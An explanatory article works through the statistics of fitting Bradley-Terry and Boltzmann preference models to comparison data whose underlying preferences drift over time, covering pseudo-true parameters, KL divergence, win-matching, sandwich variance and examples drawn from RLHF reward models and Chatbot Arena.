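# What a fixed preference model estimates when the preferences behind its data have changed

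## Comparison data, the Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann models, and drifting preferences

A preference model is a statistical model that uses people's recorded choices to estimate how much they value each option. The best-known one, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each option a single score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. AI developers fit such models to people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Collecting the comparisons can take months, and the usual fit ignores their dates. If preferences changed during collection, it is not obvious what the fitted scores measure.

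Suppose a company asks people to compare two answers to the same question, a detailed answer A and a brief answer B. In spring it collects 1,000 labels, and 800 favour A. Over the summer people tire of long answers, and only 400 of 1,000 autumn labels favour A. The company fits one reward model, a function that assigns each answer a number for later use in training, to all 2,000 labels. A won 1,200 of the 2,000 comparisons, so the model predicts that people prefer A 60% of the time. That figure is wrong for both seasons, and by autumn most people preferred B.

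### The Bradley-Terry model

Write $s_a$ for the score of option $a$. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(s_a - s_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any real number to a probability. Its inverse maps a probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A preference of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.386; 60% has log-odds of 0.405, 50% has 0, and 40% has −0.405. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring $a$ to $b$ are $s_a - s_b$.

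Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. An equivalent form gives each option a positive worth $\pi_a = e^{s_a}$, so that $a$ beats $b$ with probability $\pi_a/(\pi_a+\pi_b)$. If A, B and a third answer C have worths of 6, 4 and 1, then A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The odds multiply (1.5 × 4 = 6), so A must beat C six times in seven. The model can match any percentage for a single pair, but with three options the probabilities for two pairs determine the third, and real choices may not fit this constraint.

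Comparison data sometimes fit the Bradley-Terry model poorly even when nobody's preferences have changed, so a poor fit is not by itself evidence of drift. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous AI models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores implied.

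The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. Whoever fits the model has to choose a zero point by convention.

### The Boltzmann model

People also choose from larger sets, and for those the usual model in AI research is the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to describe many kinds of human feedback, from comparisons to switching a robot off. In its simplest form a person facing a set of options $C$ picks option $a$ with probability

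$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta r(c)}},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$, the rationality coefficient, controls how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random; at very large $\beta$ the person almost always takes the option with the highest reward.

With the worths from above, a person who sees all three answers picks A, B and C about 55%, 36% and 9% of the time. The ratio of A to B is still 6 to 4, whether or not C is on offer. (This property is known as Luce's choice axiom.) If only two options remain, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\beta r(a)}$ gives

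$$P(a \mid \{a,b\}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with $s_a = \beta r(a)$.

Choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that $\beta$ cannot be estimated separately without a calibrating reward function. Standard practice is to hold $\beta$ fixed across annotators and comparisons (Horter, Markham and colleagues, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026). If labelers grow hasty over time and $\beta$ halves, an 80% preference falls to 67%, as it would if they had come to care half as much about the difference. From here on, "utility" means $\beta$ times reward.

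### Where developers use these fits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments, relies heavily on Bradley-Terry fits. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a neural network that scores answers so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. The team then shifted the scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that almost everyone still trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimization uses the language model itself, instead of a separate reward model, to supply the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm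 of how much likelier the answer is under the model in training than under a reference model. Leaderboards score whole AI models instead of single answers. *VisionArena* (2024) writes its ranking as a logistic regression on votes, and Chatbot Arena replaced the Elo ratings of its first version with a Bradley-Terry score, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that training needs only the correct order of rewards, which would make the exact scores less important. But drift can also reverse the order, as it would for the company with two answers.

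### Maximum likelihood and KL divergence

The standard way to fit the scores is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If the model gives A a probability $q$ of winning, each label for A adds $\ln q$ to the log-likelihood and each label for B adds $\ln(1-q)$. A set of 100 labels in the proportions of the company's file has 60 for A and 40 for B.

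| Predicted probability that A wins | Score difference | Log-likelihood of the 100 labels | Loss per label against the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | −75.4 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0 | −69.3 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 0.405 | −67.3 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.386 | −77.8 | 0.105 |

The best prediction is the observed 60%. If A had won all 100 comparisons, no finite difference in scores would have been best, because a larger difference would always raise the likelihood. With many options, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins when the likelihood is at its maximum.

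The last column of the table is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the labels to the model. For a probability $p$ in the data and a prediction $q$, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

the average log-likelihood lost by predicting $q$ when $p$ generates the labels. For $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$ the terms are −0.173 and 0.277, which sum to 0.105 after rounding. The divergence is zero only when $p = q$, and it is not symmetric: predicting 60% when the truth is 80% costs 0.092. The company's model pays that price on every spring label and 0.081 on every autumn label.

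Maximizing likelihood is therefore equivalent to minimizing this divergence. With enough labels, the fit converges to the scores closest to the pooled data in KL divergence, even if no scores match those data exactly. Statisticians call that limit the pseudo-true parameter.

### Notation for several periods

A preference state is the set of utilities that governs the labels during one period. The company's case has two states and one pair, so most of the symbols are trivial.

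| Symbol | Meaning | In the company's case |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 1, \dots, T$ | period | spring, autumn |
| $w_t$ | period share: the fraction of all labels collected in period $t$ | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $d_t(a,b)$ | comparison design in period $t$: the fraction of that period's labels spent on the pair | 1, 1 |
| $d(a,b) = \sum_t w_t\, d_t(a,b)$ | overall comparison design | 1 |
| $u_t(a)$ | utility of option $a$ in period $t$ | A minus B: 1.386, then −0.405 |
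| $p_t(a,b) = \sigma(u_t(a)-u_t(b))$ | probability in period $t$ that $a$ wins | 0.8, 0.4 |
| $\bar p(a,b)$ | pooled win probability | 0.6 |
| $s_a$ | score in the fixed model | A minus B: 0.405 |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the overall design the comparison distribution: how often each pair comes up, whatever the outcome. The pooled win probability is an average over periods,

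$$\bar p(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, d_t(a,b)\, p_t(a,b)}{\sum_t w_t\, d_t(a,b)}.$$

The weight on a period is the fraction of *that pair's* labels that come from it. This equals the period share $w_t$ if the pair makes up the same proportion of the company's comparisons in every period. Otherwise, the weight can differ between pairs.

### What a fixed model assumes about time

A model with one set of scores assumes that $p_t(a,b) = \sigma(s_a - s_b)$ for every pair and every period. Under this assumption, the date carries no information about the label once the pair is known, so shuffling the dates leaves the likelihood unchanged.

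This assumption is weaker than assuming that nothing changed. Individual labels may disagree, since the model already allows for chance. The company may compare different pairs in different periods. All utilities may also rise or fall by the same amount, because the model depends only on the differences between them. If $u_t(a) = s_a + k_t$, with the same $k_t$ for every option, the assumption holds exactly.

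On Chatbot Arena, voters' standards rose while their comparisons between models stayed roughly the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of AI models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that rejected both answers as bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Yet among voters who picked a winner in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share showed no trend. (It had dropped in the first months after May 2023, based on few votes and a small set of early models.) A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to these decisive votes would therefore have shown almost no change. The rise in rejections can still affect ratings if those votes are included. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half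 a win for each side when they compute ratings. Under that rule, a model that wins two thirds of the decisive votes scores 62% when 70% of votes are decisive and 59% when only 56% are, even though no one has changed their mind about which answer is better.

When preferences between options change, a fixed model can only represent the change as randomness. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about direct preference optimization, where drift in the data looks like label noise, and proposes giving old labels less weight. The company's model likewise represents a firm spring preference and a mild autumn reversal as one weak preference that held all year.

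### Three sources of drift

The simplest source of drift is a person whose preferences change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in their analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the case for each patient was mixed. Some of that is surely inattention, but models fitted to single sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were (a weak correlation of −0.12), which random answering would not produce. Experience can also change a judgment, as in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), where participants often revised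 their first ratings of an AI answer after acting on it.

Drift can also come from a change in who does the labelling. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained on comparisons from several phases of a project and warned that they had not held their pool of crowdworkers fixed. When one set of scores was more compressed than in an earlier experiment, they attributed this mainly to a change in how the AI models generated text, but added that different workers, or workers with higher expectations, might have contributed. The Arena votes show that the pool of voters and the standards of individual voters can change at the same time. Rejections of both answers rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, and the later new voters arrived, the harsher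 they were from their first recorded vote.

Finally, the people and their tastes may stay the same while the task changes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's instructions to labelers changed during the InstructGPT project. Labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same labeler could therefore choose a useful but harmful answer during training and reject it during evaluation.

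Three different changes could have produced the company's numbers. Every labeler may have favoured A with probability 80% in spring and 40% in autumn. Alternatively, there may have been two groups whose preferences stayed the same, one favouring A 90% of the time and the other 30%, while the first group shrank from five sixths of the labelers to one sixth. Or the company may have told labelers to choose the more complete answer in spring and the answer that is quicker to read in autumn. In all three cases, A wins 800 comparisons in spring and 400 in autumn, and the file contains 1,200 wins out of 2,000.

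The fitted scores are identical because the likelihood depends only on those counts. With more options, the fit discards even more information. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, given how often each pair was compared, the Bradley-Terry model uses only each option's total number of wins from the outcomes. For example, if three labels record preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing all three would not change any score.

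If two groups of labelers each follow a Bradley-Terry model, their combined preferences need not follow one when there are three or more options, even within a single period. The pooled formula can account for this by summing over groups as well as periods, with each group as a separate preference state that has its own share of the labels and its own comparison design.

The company would still want to know which explanation is true. If people changed, the spring labels reflect tastes they no longer have. If the pool changed, both groups still exist, and how much weight each should get depends on who will use the product. If only the instructions changed, the autumn labels may be poor evidence of what anyone likes.

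## The limit of maximum likelihood when the fitted model is wrong

Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would leave the company's prediction at 60%. As data accumulate, a maximum likelihood fit of a wrong model approaches a limit called the pseudo-true parameter. Battey and Reid (2024), in *On the role of parameterization in models with a misspecified nuisance component*, credit the statistician David Cox with first deriving this limit. Peter Huber, in 1967, and White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, then established the result rigorously.

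### White's theorem

Let $g$ be the distribution that generates the data, and let $f(x;\theta)$ be the probability that the model assigns to an observation $x$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent draws from $g$.
- The parameter ranges over a closed and bounded set, and $\ln f(x;\theta)$ is continuous in $\theta$.
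- The size of $\ln f(x;\theta)$ stays below some function of $x$ that has a finite average under $g$.
- The KL divergence from $g$ to the model reaches its minimum at a single value, $\theta^*$.

The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_n$ then converges to $\theta^*$ as $n$ grows. None of the conditions requires $g$ to match the model at any value of $\theta$. If it does match at some value, that value is $\theta^*$, and the theorem reduces to the textbook result that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true parameter.

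A set of lecture notes, Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), contains the core of the proof. The estimate maximizes the average log-likelihood of the sample, and by the law of large numbers this average approaches its expectation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln f(x_i;\theta) \;\to\; E_g[\ln f(x;\theta)].$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln g(x)$ splits the expectation in two:

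$$E_g[\ln f(x;\theta)] = E_g[\ln g(x)] - D(g \,\|\, f_\theta).$$

The first term on the right does not contain $\theta$, so any $\theta$ that maximizes the expected log-likelihood also minimizes the KL divergence.

One step is still missing, because a sequence of functions can converge at every point without their maximizers converging to the maximizer of the limit. Roschitsch (2022) supplies it with a short argument in *A Note on M-Estimation for Time Series*. Suppose the sample average is within $\varepsilon$ of its expectation at every $\theta$ at once. The estimate $\hat\theta_n$ does at least as well as $\theta^*$ on the sample, so its expected log-likelihood is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best value. As the sample grows, $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Only $\theta^*$ attains the best value, so the estimate has to approach it. The second and third conditions guarantee that the sample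 average converges at every $\theta$ at once.

Geyer (2013), in *The Sandwich Estimator*, calls $\theta^*$ the best approximation to the truth that the assumed model allows, but it is best only in terms of log-likelihood. White asked in the introduction to his paper whether the limit has "any meaning", and the proof does not settle that question.

### The loss for pooled comparisons

Each observation in the company's file is a pair and a label. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the label given the pair, and does not model how the company chose the pair. Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extends White's results to conditional models like this one.

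With many labels, the average loss per label (minus the log-likelihood) approaches

$$L(s) = -\sum_{\{a,b\}} d(a,b)\Big[\bar p(a,b)\ln \sigma(s_a-s_b) + \bar p(b,a)\ln \sigma(s_b-s_a)\Big],$$

where the sum counts each pair once. The expression for a single pair is a cross-entropy, which always equals an entropy plus a KL divergence. Writing $H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ for the entropy of a label that favours the first option with probability $p$, we get

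$$L(s) = \sum_{\{a,b\}} d(a,b)\,H\big(\bar p(a,b)\big) + \sum_{\{a,b\}} d(a,b)\,D\big(\bar p(a,b)\,\|\,\sigma(s_a-s_b)\big).$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for score functions of any form, including neural networks. The first sum does not depend on the scores, so the fit minimizes the second, which is the KL divergence between pooled and fitted win probabilities, averaged over the comparison design. Each pair's weight in this average is its share of the labels, so a pair that nobody compared has no weight.

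In the company's case there is only one pair, and the divergence is zero at the fitted 60%. The whole loss of 0.673 per label is entropy, and the model's error appears only when we compare the fit with each season separately. Let $v_t$ be the fraction of a pair's labels that come from period $t$. For any prediction $q$,

$$\sum_t v_t\,D(p_t\,\|\,q) = \sum_t v_t\,D(p_t\,\|\,\bar p) + D(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

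The identity holds because the logarithms that contain $q$ multiply only the average $\sum_t v_t p_t$, which is $\bar p$. For the company, the first term on the right is the average of 0.092 and 0.081, or 0.086 per label, and no choice of $q$ can reduce it. A model with its own score difference for each season would reduce the loss from 0.673 to 0.587. Among models with one set of scores, the closest to the dated labels is also the closest to the pooled labels.

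With three or more options, the second term can be positive as well, because the pooled percentages may break the Bradley-Terry constraint.

### Matching total wins

The derivative of $\ln\sigma(x)$ is $1-\sigma(x)$, so the loss responds to a change in one option's score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_a} = -\sum_b d(a,b)\Big[\bar p(a,b)-\sigma(s_a-s_b)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every option, which gives

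$$\sum_b d(a,b)\,\sigma(s_a-s_b) \;=\; \sum_b d(a,b)\,\bar p(a,b) \;=\; \sum_t w_t\sum_b d_t(a,b)\,p_t(a,b).$$

The left side is the share of all labels that option $a$ wins under the fitted model, and the right side is the share it wins in the pooled population. The rule about total wins therefore holds in the limit, as it does for any finite dataset. It does not require the fitted model to be right about any particular pair.

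Suppose the company adds a third answer, C, and compares each of the three pairs equally often within each season. Spring provides 60% of the labels. In spring, people almost always prefer A to B and B to C. By autumn, they almost never choose A, and they choose B over C half the time. A Bradley-Terry model could describe either season on its own. The percentages below ignore differences of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

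| Pair | Spring | Autumn | Pooled | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| A over C | 100% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| B over C | 100% | 50% | 80% | 70% |

For every 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 80 = 120, and C wins 60. A and B have the same number of wins from the same number of comparisons, so they receive the same score. The fitted model therefore predicts 50 wins for each against the other. To total 120, each must also have 70 wins against C, which puts C's score 0.847 below theirs. The fitted win totals match the data exactly, but all three fitted percentages are ten points away from the pooled ones. The remaining KL divergence is 0.023 per label, and more data would not reduce it.

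A different measure of distance would give different scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its Bradley-Terry scores by least squares on the log-odds, with equal weight on every pair. For the pooled percentages in the table, that method places B above A by 0.057. It gives the same scores as maximum likelihood whenever some set of scores fits the pooled percentages exactly.

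### Existence and uniqueness

For each pair, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference is $\sigma(s_a-s_b)\,\sigma(s_b-s_a)$. This is positive everywhere, at most 1/4 when the options are tied, and about 0.045 when their scores differ by 3. If we move all the scores at once in some direction $v$, the curvature of the total loss is

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} d(a,b)\,\sigma(s_a-s_b)\,\sigma(s_b-s_a)\,(v_a-v_b)^2.$$

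The curvature is never negative, so the loss is convex (equivalently, the log-likelihood is concave) and every local minimum is a global minimum. The curvature is zero only if $v_a=v_b$ for every pair that people compared.

The options can be drawn as points, with a line between any two that appear together in the data. If every point can be reached from every other along these lines, zero curvature means that $v$ is the same for every option, so the best scores are unique apart from a constant added to all of them. If the points fall into separate groups, each group's scores can be shifted by a different constant, and the data contain no information about how scores in one group relate to scores in another. This matters for chatbot data because people usually compare answers to the same prompt. A neural reward model's scores appear to share one scale across all prompts, but adding a different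 constant for each prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

A convex function can also keep decreasing without reaching a minimum, as it does if A wins every comparison. This cannot happen in the pooled population if all utilities are finite, because every pooled probability is then strictly between 0 and 1, and a connected set of comparisons is enough to guarantee a minimum. A finite dataset must also have wins in both directions between any two groups into which we divide the options. If one group never lost to the other, raising its fitted utilities never lowers the likelihood. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points to similar existence results for related models, including the Plackett-Luce model for rankings.

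A finite maximum likelihood estimate can be easier to obtain when preferences have changed. If A wins all 50 comparisons with B in spring and loses all 50 in autumn, neither season's data has a finite estimate on its own, but the pooled data has one, a score difference of zero.

White's theorem, as stated above, restricts the parameter to a bounded set, but a score can be any number. The restriction is unnecessary when the scores have a fixed zero point and the loss is convex with a unique finite minimum, because the loss then rises in every direction away from that minimum, which keeps the estimate from growing without bound.

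Pukdee and colleagues measure how well connected a comparison graph is by its Fiedler value, an eigenvalue that is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few comparisons link its parts. Their bound on the error grows in inverse proportion to this value. They tested this on synthetic data with 16 items, keeping the true scores fixed and varying how they sampled the losing answers. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. If the class of reward models cannot represent the true scores, the bound has two extra terms that do not shrink as more labels are collected.

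For neural networks, the loss is convex in the scores but not in the network's weights, so training may stop at a local minimum. Geyer notes that different theorems apply to local and global maximizers of a likelihood. Many settings of the weights also produce the same scores, so there is no single $\theta^*$ for the weights. The decomposition into entropy and KL divergence still describes the training loss. For a table of scores, White's theorem guarantees that the fit reaches the minimum, but that guarantee does not automatically carry over to networks.

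### The Boltzmann model with linear reward

Many applications describe each option by a list of features $\phi(a)$, such as length or accuracy, and assume that utility is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(a)$. The log-probability of choosing $a$ from a set $C$ is then

$$\ln P_\theta(a\mid C) = \theta\cdot\phi(a) - \ln\sum_{c\in C}e^{\theta\cdot\phi(c)},$$

and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is the difference between the features of the chosen option and the average features that the model expects. Setting the average derivative to zero gives

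$$E[\phi(\text{chosen option})] = E_C\Big[\sum_{c\in C}P_\theta(c\mid C)\,\phi(c)\Big].$$

The expectation on the left is over the pooled choices, and the one on the right is over the sets of options people saw. The fitted model matches the average features of the chosen options. In the special case where each option has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for the rest, this means matching each option's total wins.

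Suppose answer A has 300 words and answer B has 100. If the company's labelers chose A 60% of the time, their chosen answers averaged 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220 words. With length as the only feature, the fitted weight is 0.203 per hundred words, which reproduces both the average length and the 60% preference for A.

The fitted model can be further off when people choose among more than two answers. Suppose the answers are 100, 200 and 300 words long. In spring people almost always choose the longest, and in an equally large autumn sample they almost always choose the shortest. A linear model can describe spring with a large positive weight on length and autumn with a large negative one. The average chosen length across both samples is 200 words. The model fitted to both matches that average with a weight of zero, so it predicts that people choose each answer a third of the time, including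 the 200-word answer that hardly anyone chose in either season.

The fitted weights are unique if the features vary enough within the sets of options shown. If the company only showed answers of equal accuracy, the labels would contain no information about the weight on accuracy. For pairs, the condition is that the feature differences between the two options span the feature space. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a Bayesian version of the result under this condition. Its method infers how much a user cares about each of several reward measures from the user's choices between outputs. With enough independent comparisons, the posterior distribution concentrates on the parameters that minimize expected log-loss, which are the user's true weights only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. A Bayesian fit to pooled labels therefore also converges to a KL-minimizing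 value.

### Random draws and labels in order of arrival

White's first condition holds if the company has a large archive of labels and draws from it at random. Each draw amounts to picking a period with probability $w_t$, then a pair according to that period's design, then a winner according to that period's preferences. The draws are independent and all come from the same pooled distribution. The theorem does not depend on how much preferences differ between periods.

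Labels in order of arrival do not satisfy the condition, because the early ones come from one distribution and the later ones from another. White and Domowitz (1982), in *Misspecified models with dependent observations*, took the theory beyond independent data. White's 1994 book on the subject, which Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, reviews, also covers observations whose distributions differ. In that setting the target can depend on the sample size:

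$$\theta^*_n = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n E[\ln f(x_i;\theta)].$$

Roschitsch explains that the gap between $\hat\theta_n$ and $\theta^*_n$ shrinks to zero if a uniform law of large numbers still holds and each target remains clearly better than the alternatives. The estimate and its target can both keep moving, but they converge to a fixed value if the average expected log-likelihood approaches a fixed function of $\theta$ that is maximized at a single value. This happens when the share of periods spent in each preference state converges, provided the list of states and the design in each are fixed.

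Suppose that the company's autumn preferences are permanent, and that it keeps adding new labels to its 1,000 from spring.

| Labels collected so far | Spring share | Target: probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 25% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 40.4% |

The target switches from favouring A to favouring B at 4,000 labels, 3,000 labels after preferences last changed. As autumn's share of the file approaches one, the target approaches the autumn value of 40%. If the two preference states instead alternated every 1,000 labels, their shares would each approach one half and the target would approach 60%.

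The maximum likelihood estimate need not converge. For example, the states could alternate in phases that double in length, with 1,000 labels under spring preferences, 2,000 under autumn preferences, 4,000 under spring preferences, and so on. The share of labels from the spring state would then keep swinging between about one third and two thirds, and the target would swing with it between about 53% and 67%. The estimate would follow the target closely, so it would never converge.

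A model fitted to 2,000 labels can therefore estimate a different quantity from one fitted to 10,000. If the company sees its scores change as it adds labels, it cannot conclude that preferences changed at the same time.

### The sandwich variance

For a fixed target, the remaining uncertainty is how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of one observation, and define two quantities at $\theta^*$:

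$$J = -E[\ell''(\theta^*)], \qquad V = \operatorname{Var}[\ell'(\theta^*)].$$

With independent draws from one distribution, $\sqrt n(\hat\theta_n-\theta^*)$ is approximately normal in large samples, with variance $V/J^2$, where $J$ is the curvature of the expected log-likelihood and $V$ is the variance of the slope of a single observation's log-likelihood. With several parameters, $J$ and $V$ are matrices and the variance is $J^{-1}VJ^{-1}$. Geyer explains that this formula is called a sandwich because $V$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$.

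If the model is right, $V$ equals $J$ and the variance simplifies to $1/J$. Ordinary maximum likelihood standard errors rely on this equality, which generally fails when the model is wrong. Ghosh and Song (2012), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators Under Misspecified Models*, give an example in which ordinary confidence regions contain the target less often than their stated level, and others in which the equality holds even though the model is wrong. They add that a Bayesian analysis has the same problem, since in large samples the posterior has the same centre and uncorrected variance.

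In the example with three answers, the correction is small. With 1,000 independent draws from the pooled distribution, the ordinary standard error is 0.096 for both the difference between A and C and the difference between B and C. The sandwich formula gives 0.100 for A and C and 0.092 for B and C, so the ordinary standard error is too low for the first difference and too high for the second.

How the company collected the labels can matter much more. Take one pair and two equally large periods, in which A wins with probability 0.953 and then 0.269. The log-odds are 3.01 and −1.00. The pooled probability is 0.611, with log-odds of 0.452. Let $\delta$ be the fitted score difference, and let $y$ be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The slope of one label's log-likelihood is $y-\sigma(\delta)$, and its curvature gives

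$$J = 0.611\times0.389 = 0.2377.$$

If the company draws 1,000 labels at random from a half-and-half mixture, each label favours A with probability 0.611. Then $V$ is also 0.2377, and the standard error is $\sqrt{1/(1000\times0.2377)} = 0.065$. The ordinary formula is correct here because a model fitted to a single pair can always match the pooled percentage.

If the company instead collects exactly 500 labels in each period, only the randomness within periods is left:

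$$V = \frac{0.953\times0.047+0.269\times0.731}{2} = 0.1207.$$

The standard error is now $\sqrt{0.1207/(1000\times0.2377^2)} = 0.046$. The estimate has the same target as before but varies less around it.

The difference between the two values of $V$, 0.1170, is the variance of the win probability between periods. Under random mixing, the number of labels from the first period varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 16. Each extra label from that period favours A with probability 0.953, whereas the label it replaces would have favoured A with probability 0.269. Fixing the number of labels from each period removes this variation.

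An analyst needs the labels' dates to see the difference. Without them, a sandwich formula uses each label's squared distance from 0.611 and gives 0.065 however the company collected the labels. To get 0.046, the analyst has to measure each label against the average for its period. Shuffling the file does not help, because it still contains exactly 500 labels from each period.

Dependence between labels can push the error in the other direction. Roschitsch's version of the sandwich formula for time series replaces $V$ with the variance of the scaled sum of slopes, which includes covariances between observations. Suppose 100 labelers provide ten labels each, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as it would be for 1,000 independent draws from the mixture, and the standard error rises from 0.065 to 0.089.

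### What a narrow interval measures

Under random mixing, a 95% confidence interval for the log-odds typically runs from about 0.32 to 0.58, which corresponds to probabilities between 58% and 64%. The win probabilities in the two periods were 95.3% and 26.9%, which are 39 and 22 standard errors from the estimate on the log-odds scale. With 100,000 labels, the interval would narrow to between 60.8% and 61.4%, but the estimate would be no closer to either period's win probability.

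The interval describes sampling error around the pseudo-true parameter. Its width falls with the square root of the number of labels, but the distance from that parameter to a period's preferences depends on how much the preferences changed and how many labels came from each period. If people had favoured A with probability 0.611 all along, random draws would produce exactly the same distribution of undated files, estimates and intervals. Distinguishing changed preferences from constant ones therefore requires a test that uses dates or other information about the labels.

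Shen and colleagues checked their 90% intervals on choices simulated from their own model, in which each user has one fixed set of weights. The intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25. This is good evidence that the method computes its intervals correctly, but because the simulated preferences never changed, it does not show how often the intervals would contain a user's current weights after a change of mind.

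Even when a preference has not changed, its true value can lie far outside the interval. Battey and Reid study when an estimate of one parameter remains accurate although other parts of the model are wrong. In one of their examples, which compares a treated and an untreated twin in each pair, a wrong assumption about how families differ does not bias the estimated treatment effect in large samples. The same is not true of a Bradley-Terry fit in general. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 80% in two equally large periods, and only their opinion of C changes. C loses almost every comparison in the first period and wins almost every one in the second. If the company compares the three pairs equally often, then for every 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 130, B wins 70 and C wins 100. The only scores that match these totals put C halfway between A and B, and give A a 69.7% chance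 of beating B. With more labels, the interval narrows around 69.7%, although the true figure was 80% throughout.

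## Two-period examples worked through

When a file compares only two options, changes of opinion about a third cannot distort the fit. The only remaining effect comes from mixing periods, and a few lines of arithmetic can calculate it. Much of the relevant theory comes from research on people who disagree with one another, but it applies equally to people whose own preferences have changed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for both cases, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. One of its examples is the date of a comparison.

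### The log-odds of an average

Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be A's utility minus B's in the first and second periods, and let $w$ be the first period's share of the labels. The pooled probability that A wins and the fitted score difference are

$$\bar p = w\,\sigma(\Delta_1) + (1-w)\,\sigma(\Delta_2), \qquad \delta^* = \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

The mean utility difference is $m = w\Delta_1 + (1-w)\Delta_2$. To calculate it from win rates, we convert each period's rate to log-odds and then average. The fit instead averages the win rates first and then converts the result to log-odds. The two orders give different answers because the logistic function is curved. In the company's case, the log-odds of 1.386 and −0.405 have a mean of 0.490, but the fitted difference is 0.405.

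The gap is larger when preferences are stronger:

| Utility differences | Period shares | Pooled probability that A wins | Fit $\delta^*$ | Mean difference $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.690 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4, −2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.464 | −0.14 | 0.4 |

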